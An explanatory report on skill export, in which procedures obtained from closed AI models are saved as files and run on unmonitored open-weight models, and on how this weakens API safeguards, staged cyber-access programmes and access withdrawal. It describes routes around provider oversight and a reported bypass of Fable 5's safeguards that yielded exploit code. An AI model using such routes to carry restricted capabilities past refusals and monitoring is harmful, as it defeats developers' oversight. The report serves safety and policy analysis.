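# Skill export: whether API safeguards and staged access still hold when procedures can be saved and rerun on other models

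## What skill files are and what access controls assume

Skill export means saving a procedure obtained from one AI model as a file of written instructions and running it on another model. Developers of the most capable models often keep them on their own servers, where they can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse. A saved procedure leaves those servers, and if it works well on a model that nobody monitors, the developer loses some control over what people do with its model's work. Almost all the research so far on how much control it loses has used harmless work, such as spreadsheets, web search and software tasks, so there is little evidence on dangerous procedures.

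### Weights, APIs and safeguards

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A computer uses them to turn a written request into a reply, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a company can keep the weights private, give some users limited access, or let anyone download them. A model that anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies once its weights are published.

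Most people who use a closed model, one whose weights stay private, reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send requests to the model on the provider's servers and receive text back. API-level safeguards are the protections the provider applies when a request comes in: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that flag or block suspicious requests and answers), monitoring, and account bans. Some providers also check who their customers are.

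These protections do much less for an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that people who run a model themselves can switch off an external filter, and that further training can undo the refusals. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

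A model alone only produces text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, files and a loop in which to act. A model working inside a harness is usually called an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses built around each company's own models. Others, such as the open-source OpenHands and Goose, accept a model from any provider.

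### Inside a skill file

An agent normally keeps nothing from a task it finishes. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes procedural knowledge as locked in transcripts that disappear when the session ends, so the agent has to work out the same routine again the next time. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023, was an early attempt to fix this. It wrote routines for itself as code and kept them in a growing library. The current form of the idea comes from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and the company published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

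Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with the skill's name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by instructions in any layout. The folder may also hold scripts that the agent can run, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables.

An invented skill for summarising expense claims might look like this:

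```
monthly-expense-summary/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/check_totals.py
└── references/categories.md
```

```
---
name: monthly-expense-summary
description: Turns a spreadsheet of expense claims into totals by
  month and category. Use when the user has a list of claims and
  wants a monthly summary.
---

1. Work on a copy of the workbook. Leave the original alone.
2. Check the date column before grouping. Convert any dates stored
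   as text, or those rows will drop out of the monthly totals.
3. Assign each claim a category from references/categories.md.
   Put the rest under "Unsorted" and list them for the user.
4. Treat two rows as duplicates only if claimant, date, amount
   and receipt number all match.
5. Build the summary: months down the side, categories across.
6. Run scripts/check_totals.py. If the summary and the claims
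   disagree, find the missing rows before you report anything.
```

Most of the value is in steps 2 and 4. Someone learns rules like these by getting a total wrong, and a model that starts with them can avoid the mistake. The script in step 6 does its arithmetic the same way on every run, whichever model starts it.

When an agent with dozens of installed skills starts up, the harness loads only each skill's name and description, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). When a task matches a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 500 lines. It opens scripts and reference documents only as it needs them. According to Anthropic, this means a skill can contain an effectively unlimited amount of material, so an exported procedure can include a small manual and still leave the model room for the task.

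People write skills by hand, but models also write them, and Anthropic and OpenAI encourage this. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude, as they work, to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documentation points Codex users to a built-in skill creator, and users can keep the finished folder in their home directory. Saving a procedure from a closed model is therefore ordinary use of the product and doesn't look suspicious.

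Many products can also read the folder. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* lists 33, including products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and open-source harnesses that run any model. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark design from Oxford, describes skills as standard in every major harness.

### The argument for control through an API

The reasoning behind API-based control is older than skill files. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, set it out when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example of a model available only through an API. He observed that a developer can share software as information, by publishing it, or lend it as a tool, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without handing over the building. Lending leaves the developer in charge. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

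1. The capability is in the weights.
2. Anyone who lacks the weights must ask the provider's model each time they want to use the capability.
3. Each request passes the API-level safeguards.
4. So the provider can refuse requests, observe how people use the model, patch its defences and withdraw access.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a longer list of the controls available to a developer that hosts its model, including rate limits and abuse investigations, and notes that none of them apply to a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded. This is the standard argument for keeping a dangerous model closed. It treats the escape of the weights as the event to prevent and assumes that using a capability requires sending a request.

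Skill export puts premises 2 and 3 in question. Suppose an accountant spends an afternoon working out the expense procedure above with a closed model (the source model), and every request passes the provider's safeguards. She saves the procedure as a skill, and the next month an open-weight model on her laptop (the receiving model) follows it to summarise the new claims. The provider can't check this second use because it involves no request to the provider. This is harmless for expense claims, but a procedure that the provider did care about could be exported in the same way.

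Premise 2 was arguably never strictly true, since users have always been able to keep what a model gave them, whether a recipe or a working program, and reuse it without asking again. But a skill file keeps more than a finished answer does, because it records a method that a model can adapt to new cases. A saved program that sums column D fails when the claims move to column F, but a model following the written procedure can find the right column in the new workbook and carry on, using its own judgement where the file leaves room for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for skills, requires each skill to hold expertise for a class of problems and rejects any that contains the solution to a particular test task. A skill file's usefulness therefore depends on how well the receiving model can carry out the method.

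Writing about a related problem, Shevlane argued that withholding selected facts works poorly for "how to" information, because people end up knowing either too little to do anything or enough to do harm as well. Whoever shares such information also cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. He proposed letting people use the tool while guarding whatever they would need to modify or rebuild it. That approach does not cover skill files, which contain how-to information that the tool produces in normal use and that users can obtain without modifying or rebuilding the model.

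Each of the provider's powers in the conclusion therefore covers the making of the file and stops there.

| Power | While the user works with the source model | Once the file runs on a receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Covers every request | No request arrives; only the receiving model's own refusals remain, if it has any |
| Observe | The provider can see the procedure take shape | The provider cannot see how often the file runs, or for what |
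| Patch | Changes what later users can obtain | Existing files stay as they were |
| Withdraw | Ends the account's access, or the model's availability | Existing files keep working |

The right-hand column applies when the receiving model runs on the user's own hardware. If the model sits behind a second company's API, that company's safeguards apply to the later runs, although the company has no record of how the procedure was created.

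Premise 1 survives in the form that matters most: a skill does nothing without a capable model to follow it. In the words of Li and colleagues, a skill is "neither model weights nor an executable tool by itself". They ran 87 professional tasks, from office work to natural science, on 18 combinations of model and harness, with and without skills that human contributors had supplied. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. All three of the following rows come from the same harness, OpenHands:

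| Model | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% |

With the skill files, GLM 5.1 passed more tasks than GPT-5.5 did without them. Flash Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, gained almost nothing from the same files. These figures don't measure skill export, because people with relevant expertise supplied the skills and no closed model's procedure was tested. The setting was also favourable. *SkillBuffBench* argues that, in general, most evidence on skills comes from tests in which somebody has already picked the right skill for the task.

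A strong model can also write a bad skill file. On three of the configurations, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skills before it had solved anything, then solve the task with only those skills. Results fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below the score with no skills, partly because some of the files contained errors stated with confidence. The accountant's file has a better starting point because it is written after an afternoon of trial and error. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) find that skills refined through trial runs can help models other than the one that developed them.

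Even premise 1 is only roughly true, since the same weights perform differently depending on the software around them. With the same skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of the SkillsBench tasks in Google's harness and 52.8% in OpenHands. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats such gains as a general problem for rules that apply only to models, and notes that these rules depend heavily on closed models keeping a lead over open-weight ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the lead at 6 to 12 months.

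A shrinking lead affects skill export in two opposing ways. A better receiving model follows an exported procedure more reliably, but it is also more likely to work out an equally good procedure unaided, in which case the export adds nothing. Export should matter most when a method is hard to find but comparatively easy to follow.

### Weight theft, distillation and jailbreaks

Providers already defend against several ways of getting capability out of a closed model, but those defences are poorly suited to skill export.

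A skill file holds one procedure in plain text, whereas a thief who copies the weights has the whole model, including abilities that nobody has yet thought to use. Server security is the main defence against theft, but it doesn't stop someone from writing a skill file, because that requires no break-in.

Distillation comes closer, because it too works from the model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. In the same post, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation changes the receiving model's weights and can improve it on many tasks,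 whereas skill export changes no weights, helps only with the tasks that the file covers, and stops helping when someone deletes the folder. Skill export also needs far less traffic. Shevlane suggested query quotas to hinder people who train copies of a model, but a quota tight enough to stop someone from working out a single procedure would also stop most paying customers. The difference in traffic is smaller for some methods, which refine a skill over many trial runs.

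A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Export concerns what happens to a procedure after the source model has produced it, and most export involves no jailbreak, as with the expense claims. If the source model refuses, there is no procedure to save, so its refusals are the most valuable API-level safeguard against harmful export. But a failed refusal now does more harm than it used to, because the user can save the procedure and reuse it without a second jailbreak. Without export, the user would have to get past the refusal again for the next case, which would give the provider another chance to notice.

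### Who made the file, and who holds it

How much a provider loses depends on who the user is, and evidence about one kind of user is not enough to establish how much the provider loses with another.

An ordinary API user works under the full set of safeguards and can save only what the source model will give any customer. Once the user runs the saved skill on another model, the provider can no longer monitor its use, notice patterns, or cut the user off. The useful test for this case is to compare the exported skill with one the receiving model develops itself. If the receiving model's own skill is as good, a user who wanted to avoid monitoring did not need the source model, and its safeguards were protecting little.

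Under staged access, a developer releases a model, or its riskier functions, first to users it has vetted and only later, or never, to everyone. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals, is one such programme. The developer deliberately relaxes some refusals for these users, so it relies mainly on the vetting to prevent misuse. But the vetting happens before the work starts and covers only the applicant, not where a saved file might be a year later. An honest user could unintentionally weaken the arrangement by saving a useful procedure and sharing it with colleagues who never applied. The risk depends partly on how much of the restricted model's advantage over public models can be saved in a file. Tests on spreadsheets can suggest an answer for procedures in general, but they cannot give one for the restricted functions.

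Someone who only receives the file has never encountered the source model's safeguards and has no account there to ban. Whether this person gets a result depends on the quality of the file, the ability of the receiving model, any refusals that model still has, and any screening by the site that hosts the file. Unlike the other two, the recipient has only the text and must hope that its author wrote down everything that mattered. The accountant knows why step 4 asks for a receipt number, and if the procedure breaks on an unusual workbook, she can go back to the source model and fix it.

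## Restricted releases in 2026: Trusted Access for Cyber and Claude Mythos Preview

Staged access in AI goes back to GPT-2, a text generator made by OpenAI. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version because it feared misuse of the larger ones, and it released the full model that November. Each stage made weights public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the weights on their servers and decide who may make which requests.

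Both companies are especially strict about cybersecurity, because the same request can serve defence or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from an owner who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them. A model that refuses every such request is little use to defenders, so the companies relax the refusals for people they have checked. These people can obtain procedures that ordinary customers can't, and exporting those procedures would matter most. There seems to be no published test of whether they work on another model, since research on transfer has almost entirely used harmless tasks.

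### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. For ordinary users, that model refuses clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity. Both safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. The programme let security professionals verify their identity to reduce these interruptions. Willison (2026) says the check uses a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invite-only programme.

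In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and is further trained for tasks such as checking a compiled program for malware without its source code. OpenAI first offered the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might limit use of this more permissive model under zero data retention, where the provider stores no prompts or replies, and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

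By May there were three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

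Later figures show how large that difference in permission can be. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, within the company's programme for defenders. Blue members use the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its system-level cyber guardrails, while Red members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a test set of higher-risk requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2%. The standard model completed 1.5%, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Removing the system-level guardrails therefore made almost no difference on these requests, and nearly all the change came from training the model to refuse less.

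A user of a Cyber model can thus save procedures that the public model would have refused to write but may be able to follow. If someone loads those procedures into the public model, OpenAI's safeguards can still block the work, but they don't apply to an open-weight model.

OpenAI also planned different safeguards for the public and for approved defenders when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company delayed Astra in August after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. At the start of September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it planned to give approved defenders less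 restrictive safeguards through Daybreak.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which by its own account could do more than its public models. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

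The terms limited partners to defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also asked partners to share information and best practices with one another as far as they could. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

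A week later Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement. It released the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. When Fable's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy the leading laboratories were converging on.

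On 6 October Anthropic opened the restricted models to many more people through three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum users | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | 75 | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
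| Specialized Access | Organisations, after a review that involves the US government | 25 | Authorised testing of power grids and other critical systems |

Every tier includes Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations had a model of this class. Anthropic has good reason to admit more people, since most of the world's software has no Glasswing partner looking after it. But with each wave of approvals, more people can save procedures from these models, and Anthropic has less time to examine each applicant.

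### Rules on keeping and sharing files

The two companies' published programme pages contain no rule on whether members may keep a procedure after their access ends or run it on another company's model.

According to OpenAI's announcements, trusted users must still follow its general Usage Policies and Terms of Use, which prohibit conduct such as stealing data, deploying malware and testing systems without authorisation. The Daybreak tiers also come with binding user agreements, which may add further restrictions. The announcements do not cover saved procedures.

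Anthropic has published more, and its position on sharing is fairly permissive. The first Glasswing agreements contained confidentiality clauses, which partners had requested, according to an Anthropic spokesperson's statement reprinted by Becker's Hospital Review. Critics worried that a small group of large companies was withholding information that others needed, and a member of Congress asked Anthropic to reconsider. In May the company told partners that they could share, at their own discretion, "findings, best practices, tools or code developed through the program", in the words of The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists security teams at other firms, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public among the permitted recipients. Quartz (2026)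 adds that the norms of responsible disclosure apply, which generally means giving maintainers time to fix a flaw before describing it in public.

Anthropic doesn't mention skill files, but a written method for sorting vulnerability reports seems to count as a best practice or a tool. If so, a Glasswing partner may share it with people Anthropic hasn't vetted. Anthropic may well want this, since it has said that others should copy its partners' methods widely, and it gives trusted security teams, on request, tools it built to help those partners find flaws. A confidentiality rule that kept every procedure inside the programme would also have kept useful defensive methods from the hospitals and small software projects that most need them.

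The newer Cyber Verification Program is stricter about customers. Members may use it only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic approves broader use. In an approved managed service, the member's staff operate the model, and the customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. A member that serves customers without approval can lose its access. These rules stop a company from reselling the model's help, but they don't address what its own employees save. Applicants also accept further terms in Anthropic's online portal, which could include a rule on saved files.

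An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that someone will divert, pass on or repurpose advanced capabilities as a factor in its decisions. Anthropic weighs that risk when it reviews an application, before the applicant has made any files.

Older contract clauses about copying don't fit this case well either. In its March 2024 commercial terms, Anthropic (2024) barred customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models. Someone who saves a procedure for their own use isn't training a model and may not be competing with anyone.

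Another approach is to limit what users receive. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk, and that the risk is much lower when a user can receive only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, works this way. Customers choose code, Mythos scans it in the background, and they get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They can't ask the model how it searched, so they have little procedure to save. However, this approach doesn't help researchers whose work requires a long exchange with the model.

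| Control | What it acts on | Does it still act on a file the user keeps? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and vetting | Person | No. A later recipient has passed no check |
| Refusals and classifiers | Request and output | No. They affect only what goes into the file |
| Monitoring and stored records | Request and output | No, though the provider may for a time have a record of how the user made the file |
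| User limits and login security | Account | No |
| Company-controlled devices and outbound network controls | Account, through the organisation's equipment | Perhaps, while the file stays on that equipment |
| Finished results only | Output | The customer has little procedure to keep, but staff who operate the model may have one |
| Usage policies and programme terms | Person | Perhaps in law, if the terms cover it. The provider cannot see a breach |
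| Withdrawal of access | Account | No |

Anthropic requires device and network controls for Red Team and Specialized Access, presumably to keep intruders away from the model, but an employer could also use them to notice or stop someone copying a sensitive file. The employer would have to do this itself, and Defense Access, the largest tier, doesn't require such controls.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

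Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US export control directive that forced it to withdraw both models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

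The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government has not published its own assessment. If the finding is right, the order withdrew a capability that people could already get elsewhere.

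On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter as ending the licence requirement for any export "of the Mythos or Fable models". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

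The withdrawal quickly stopped new requests to both models. For those 18 days and the night that followed, nobody outside the handful of approved organisations could send either model a request through Anthropic's apps, its API or the cloud companies that resell it.

Anthropic's statements don't mention files that users had kept, so any effect on saved work has to be inferred. Someone who saved a skill with Fable 5 on 10 June presumably still had the folder on 13 June and could have run it on Opus 4.8 or another company's model. The order concerned access to two models, not saved instructions. US export law can also cover technical information, so a future order might name outputs, but officials would have to find the copies to enforce it.

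Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited how much users could have saved. If a similar order came after vetted partners had used a model for six months, far more saved procedures would remain, including those already passed to other organisations.

Anthropic also patched the weakness by training a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The classifier blocks new attempts to use the technique but does not affect files that earlier users created with it and saved.

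### What delay buys

Neither company claims that restricted access will keep these abilities scarce permanently. Anthropic has described Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models become generally available or reach malicious users. In June, it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

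For skill export, the more relevant date is when an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both estimates are shorter than the older ones that Casper and colleagues cite.

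If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough at best, because the lag was measured across many models and may not hold for one that its developer regards as a leap. An open model can also match a closed one on a test but fall short in longer, messier work.

Abilities also move quickly from restricted models into ordinary products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access, scored 78.3%. On that measure, the safeguards on Opus 5.5 are the main thing keeping the public from an ability that Anthropic had restricted.

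A month of restricted access is worth much more if maintainers spend it installing fixes than if reports of flaws sit unread. Anthropic says that models now find flaws faster than people can verify, report and repair them.

An exported file that describes one flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the affected systems are patched. A general method for finding flaws stays useful longer because it applies to software that nobody has checked yet. If an open-weight model can already follow such a method, exporting it gives people outside the access program some of the restricted model's capability before the wider release.

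It is unknown how much of the delay could disappear this way. In SkillsBench, skill files lifted an open-weight model past a stronger closed one, but humans wrote the files and the tasks were harmless. Finding a new vulnerability may depend more on judgement during the search than on steps a user could write down. If so, a saved procedure would carry over only a small part of Mythos's ability, and restricting access to the model would protect more than the table of controls suggests.

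## Hugging Face's upskill: a closed model writes skills for open models

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and makes software for running them, has published a simple example of skill export. In January 2026 its staff used Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model, to write code for a graphics chip, turned the session into a skill file, and tested skills of this kind on open-weight models. They did this openly, to show readers how to save money. *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (2026) recommends creating skills with expensive models and using them with smaller ones.

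### What a CUDA kernel is

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small cores that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and running an AI model consists mostly of such operations. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and a kernel is a short program that runs on the GPU. Most programmers never write one, because libraries such as PyTorch already contain kernels for common operations. A custom kernel can be faster, for instance by combining two operations so that the chip doesn't have to store the first result and fetch it again for the second.

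Kernels are hard to write because the details differ from chip to chip. Hugging Face's *Custom Kernels for All from Codex and Claude* (2026) gives the example of three Nvidia GPUs with different memory sizes, memory speeds and supported features. A kernel also has to fit the conventions of the library that calls it. Most of these facts are public, but programmers have to collect them from manuals and forum answers, which takes a long time. The facts suit a skill file well because they take very little space to write down once collected.

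### From a session to a file

The staff first worked through the task with Claude in Claude Code. They gave instructions, checked the results and added links to documentation, and Claude eventually built a kernel, "but not without some help". They then saved a trace, which is a record of the whole session.

Next, a model turns the trace into a skill. A user can ask for this in the same session or give the trace to a new one. Hugging Face also offers a command-line tool called upskill. It writes the skill, generates test cases, runs a model on them with and without the skill, and revises the skill where the model fails.

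To move the skill, the user copies its folder to the directory from which the other harness loads skills. The tutorial uses GLM-4.7-Flash as the receiving model, a small open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer, where Anthropic can't monitor it.

The main file in the tutorial is about 520 tokens long, roughly a page. It explains how to lay out the project and which settings the H100 chip needs. Hugging Face estimates that collecting this knowledge from documentation would take hours. Most public skills have a longer main file. SkillsBench (Li et al.) measured about 767,000 skills and found a median of 1,200 tokens.

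### Scores and test cases

The file helped some models much more than others:

| Model | Effect of the skill |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash (open-weight) | Score rose from 40% to 85% |
| Claude Sonnet | Score rose from 60% to 95% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (open-weight) | Higher accuracy with fewer tokens |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | Hugging Face suggests regenerating the skill |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No clear gain in accuracy, and more tokens used |

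An earlier skill, based only on existing documentation, made some models less accurate. But Hugging Face claims that a skill that works on a weaker model will "definitely" work on a stronger one. Its result for Opus 4.5 is a counterexample, if "work" means improve the score.

The percentages need some caution because they come from program output printed in the tutorial, and parts of that output don't match the commands above it. For example, one command tests Claude Haiku and Kimi, but some of the results below it are for Haiku and Sonnet. The percentages may be sample figures rather than a record of one experiment. A reader also commented that the evaluation step kept failing, and that a wrong option could make the tool test a different model from the one the user intended.

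The test cases are a bigger problem. In one, the model must write a configuration file for the H100, and any answer that contains "9.0", the number that identifies the chip's set of features, passes. In another, the model must write a basic kernel, and the answer is checked for the name of a standard CUDA file. The skill contains "9.0", so a model can pass the first test by copying it. By default, Opus writes both the skill and the tests, so they are likely to cover the same facts. A rise from 40% to 85% is good evidence that GLM read and used the skill, but it doesn't show that GLM can write a working kernel.

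Hugging Face did test working kernels in its February follow-up, using a larger skill that added scripts and reference guides. Claude and Codex used it to write kernels for RMSNorm, an operation that rescales numbers inside a model. On an H100, the new kernels ran on average 1.88 times as fast as PyTorch's version in a video generator and 1.94 times as fast in a language model. But Hugging Face reports no comparison with kernels written without the skill, and no open-weight model wrote any of the kernels. Neither experiment therefore shows that an exported file enabled an open-weight model to write a working kernel.

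A contest for GPU code is a better template for such a test. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a University of Washington team won awards with code written entirely by agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The contest judged entries on correctness and speed. An open-weight model could attempt the same problems with and without a skill written by one of these closed models.

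Even a good result on that test would not show whether the closed model was necessary. Hugging Face didn't compare Claude's skill with one GLM had developed for itself. When a reader asked whether an open-weight model could produce both the trace and the skill, a co-author of the post replied that it could, and that only test-case generation was tied to Opus.

### Skills written by people

SkillsBench avoids the weakest part of Hugging Face's test. Each of its 87 tasks runs in an isolated environment, where an automatic check inspects the finished work. Every combination of model and harness attempts each task three times without skills and three times with them. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them and decide to use them. Contributors drew the skills from public collections or their own professional experience, and reviewers removed any that gave away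 answers.

The average gain was 16.6 percentage points, but gains varied widely between tasks. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river flow records. Without skills, they mostly improvised a statistical method, and 1.9% of attempts passed. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's method and the functions that implement it, 68.5% passed. A few lines of specialist knowledge accounted for most of the improvement here, and a few facts about the H100 might do the same for a kernel.

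Some of the gain may still be specific to the benchmark. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the helpful skills often stated the exact file format or mathematical property that the check tested. This isn't cheating, since a professional would also need to get these details right.

Short skills also did better than long ones. The two groups with the shortest skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points. The group with the longest skills raised them by 0.7 points, but it included only five tasks. Skills lowered the average result on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a heavier method than the task needed. Weaker models may have particular trouble with such methods, as the Skill Transfer experiment found.

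Open-weight models can now use these files very well. When Vals AI, an evaluation company, reran Li and colleagues' benchmark on newer models, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first in the runs with skills. It scored 69.8% at $0.09 per test, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52. Part of that lead may come from DeepSeek's own ability, and people wrote the skills, not a model. Still, for tasks like these, a user with a good skill file has little need to run it on an expensive closed model.

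### Skills that models write for themselves

Skill export also depends on whether a model can write a good skill file, and the first version of SkillsBench suggested that it couldn't. *AI-Generated Agent Skills Are Pointless*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that human-written skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. The benchmark's current version reports the larger losses described earlier.

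According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, an engineer writing about the first version on HackerNoon objected that the benchmark had a fresh agent write a skill and use it immediately. He compared this to asking a model to think harder before it starts. A skill is useful when it records something a fresh model wouldn't know, and a model that hasn't attempted the task has had no chance to learn such things. The engineer ran his own test with skills from real debugging sessions and got much stronger results, but O'Reilly gives no figures.

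His objection also applies to the current version. The model that writes the skill may inspect the task and its files, but its instructions include the sentence "Do not solve the task directly." A new session, with no access to the first model's reasoning, then attempts the task. This is a fair test of whether a model can write useful advice in advance, but Hugging Face's staff had Claude build the kernel before it wrote the skill.

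Li and colleagues also found several causes of the losses that had little to do with the skills' content. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened or mentioned its skill. In one Claude Code run, the model produced a correct 3D file while preparing the skill, but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task. It then spent the rest of the run on the skill and never submitted an answer.

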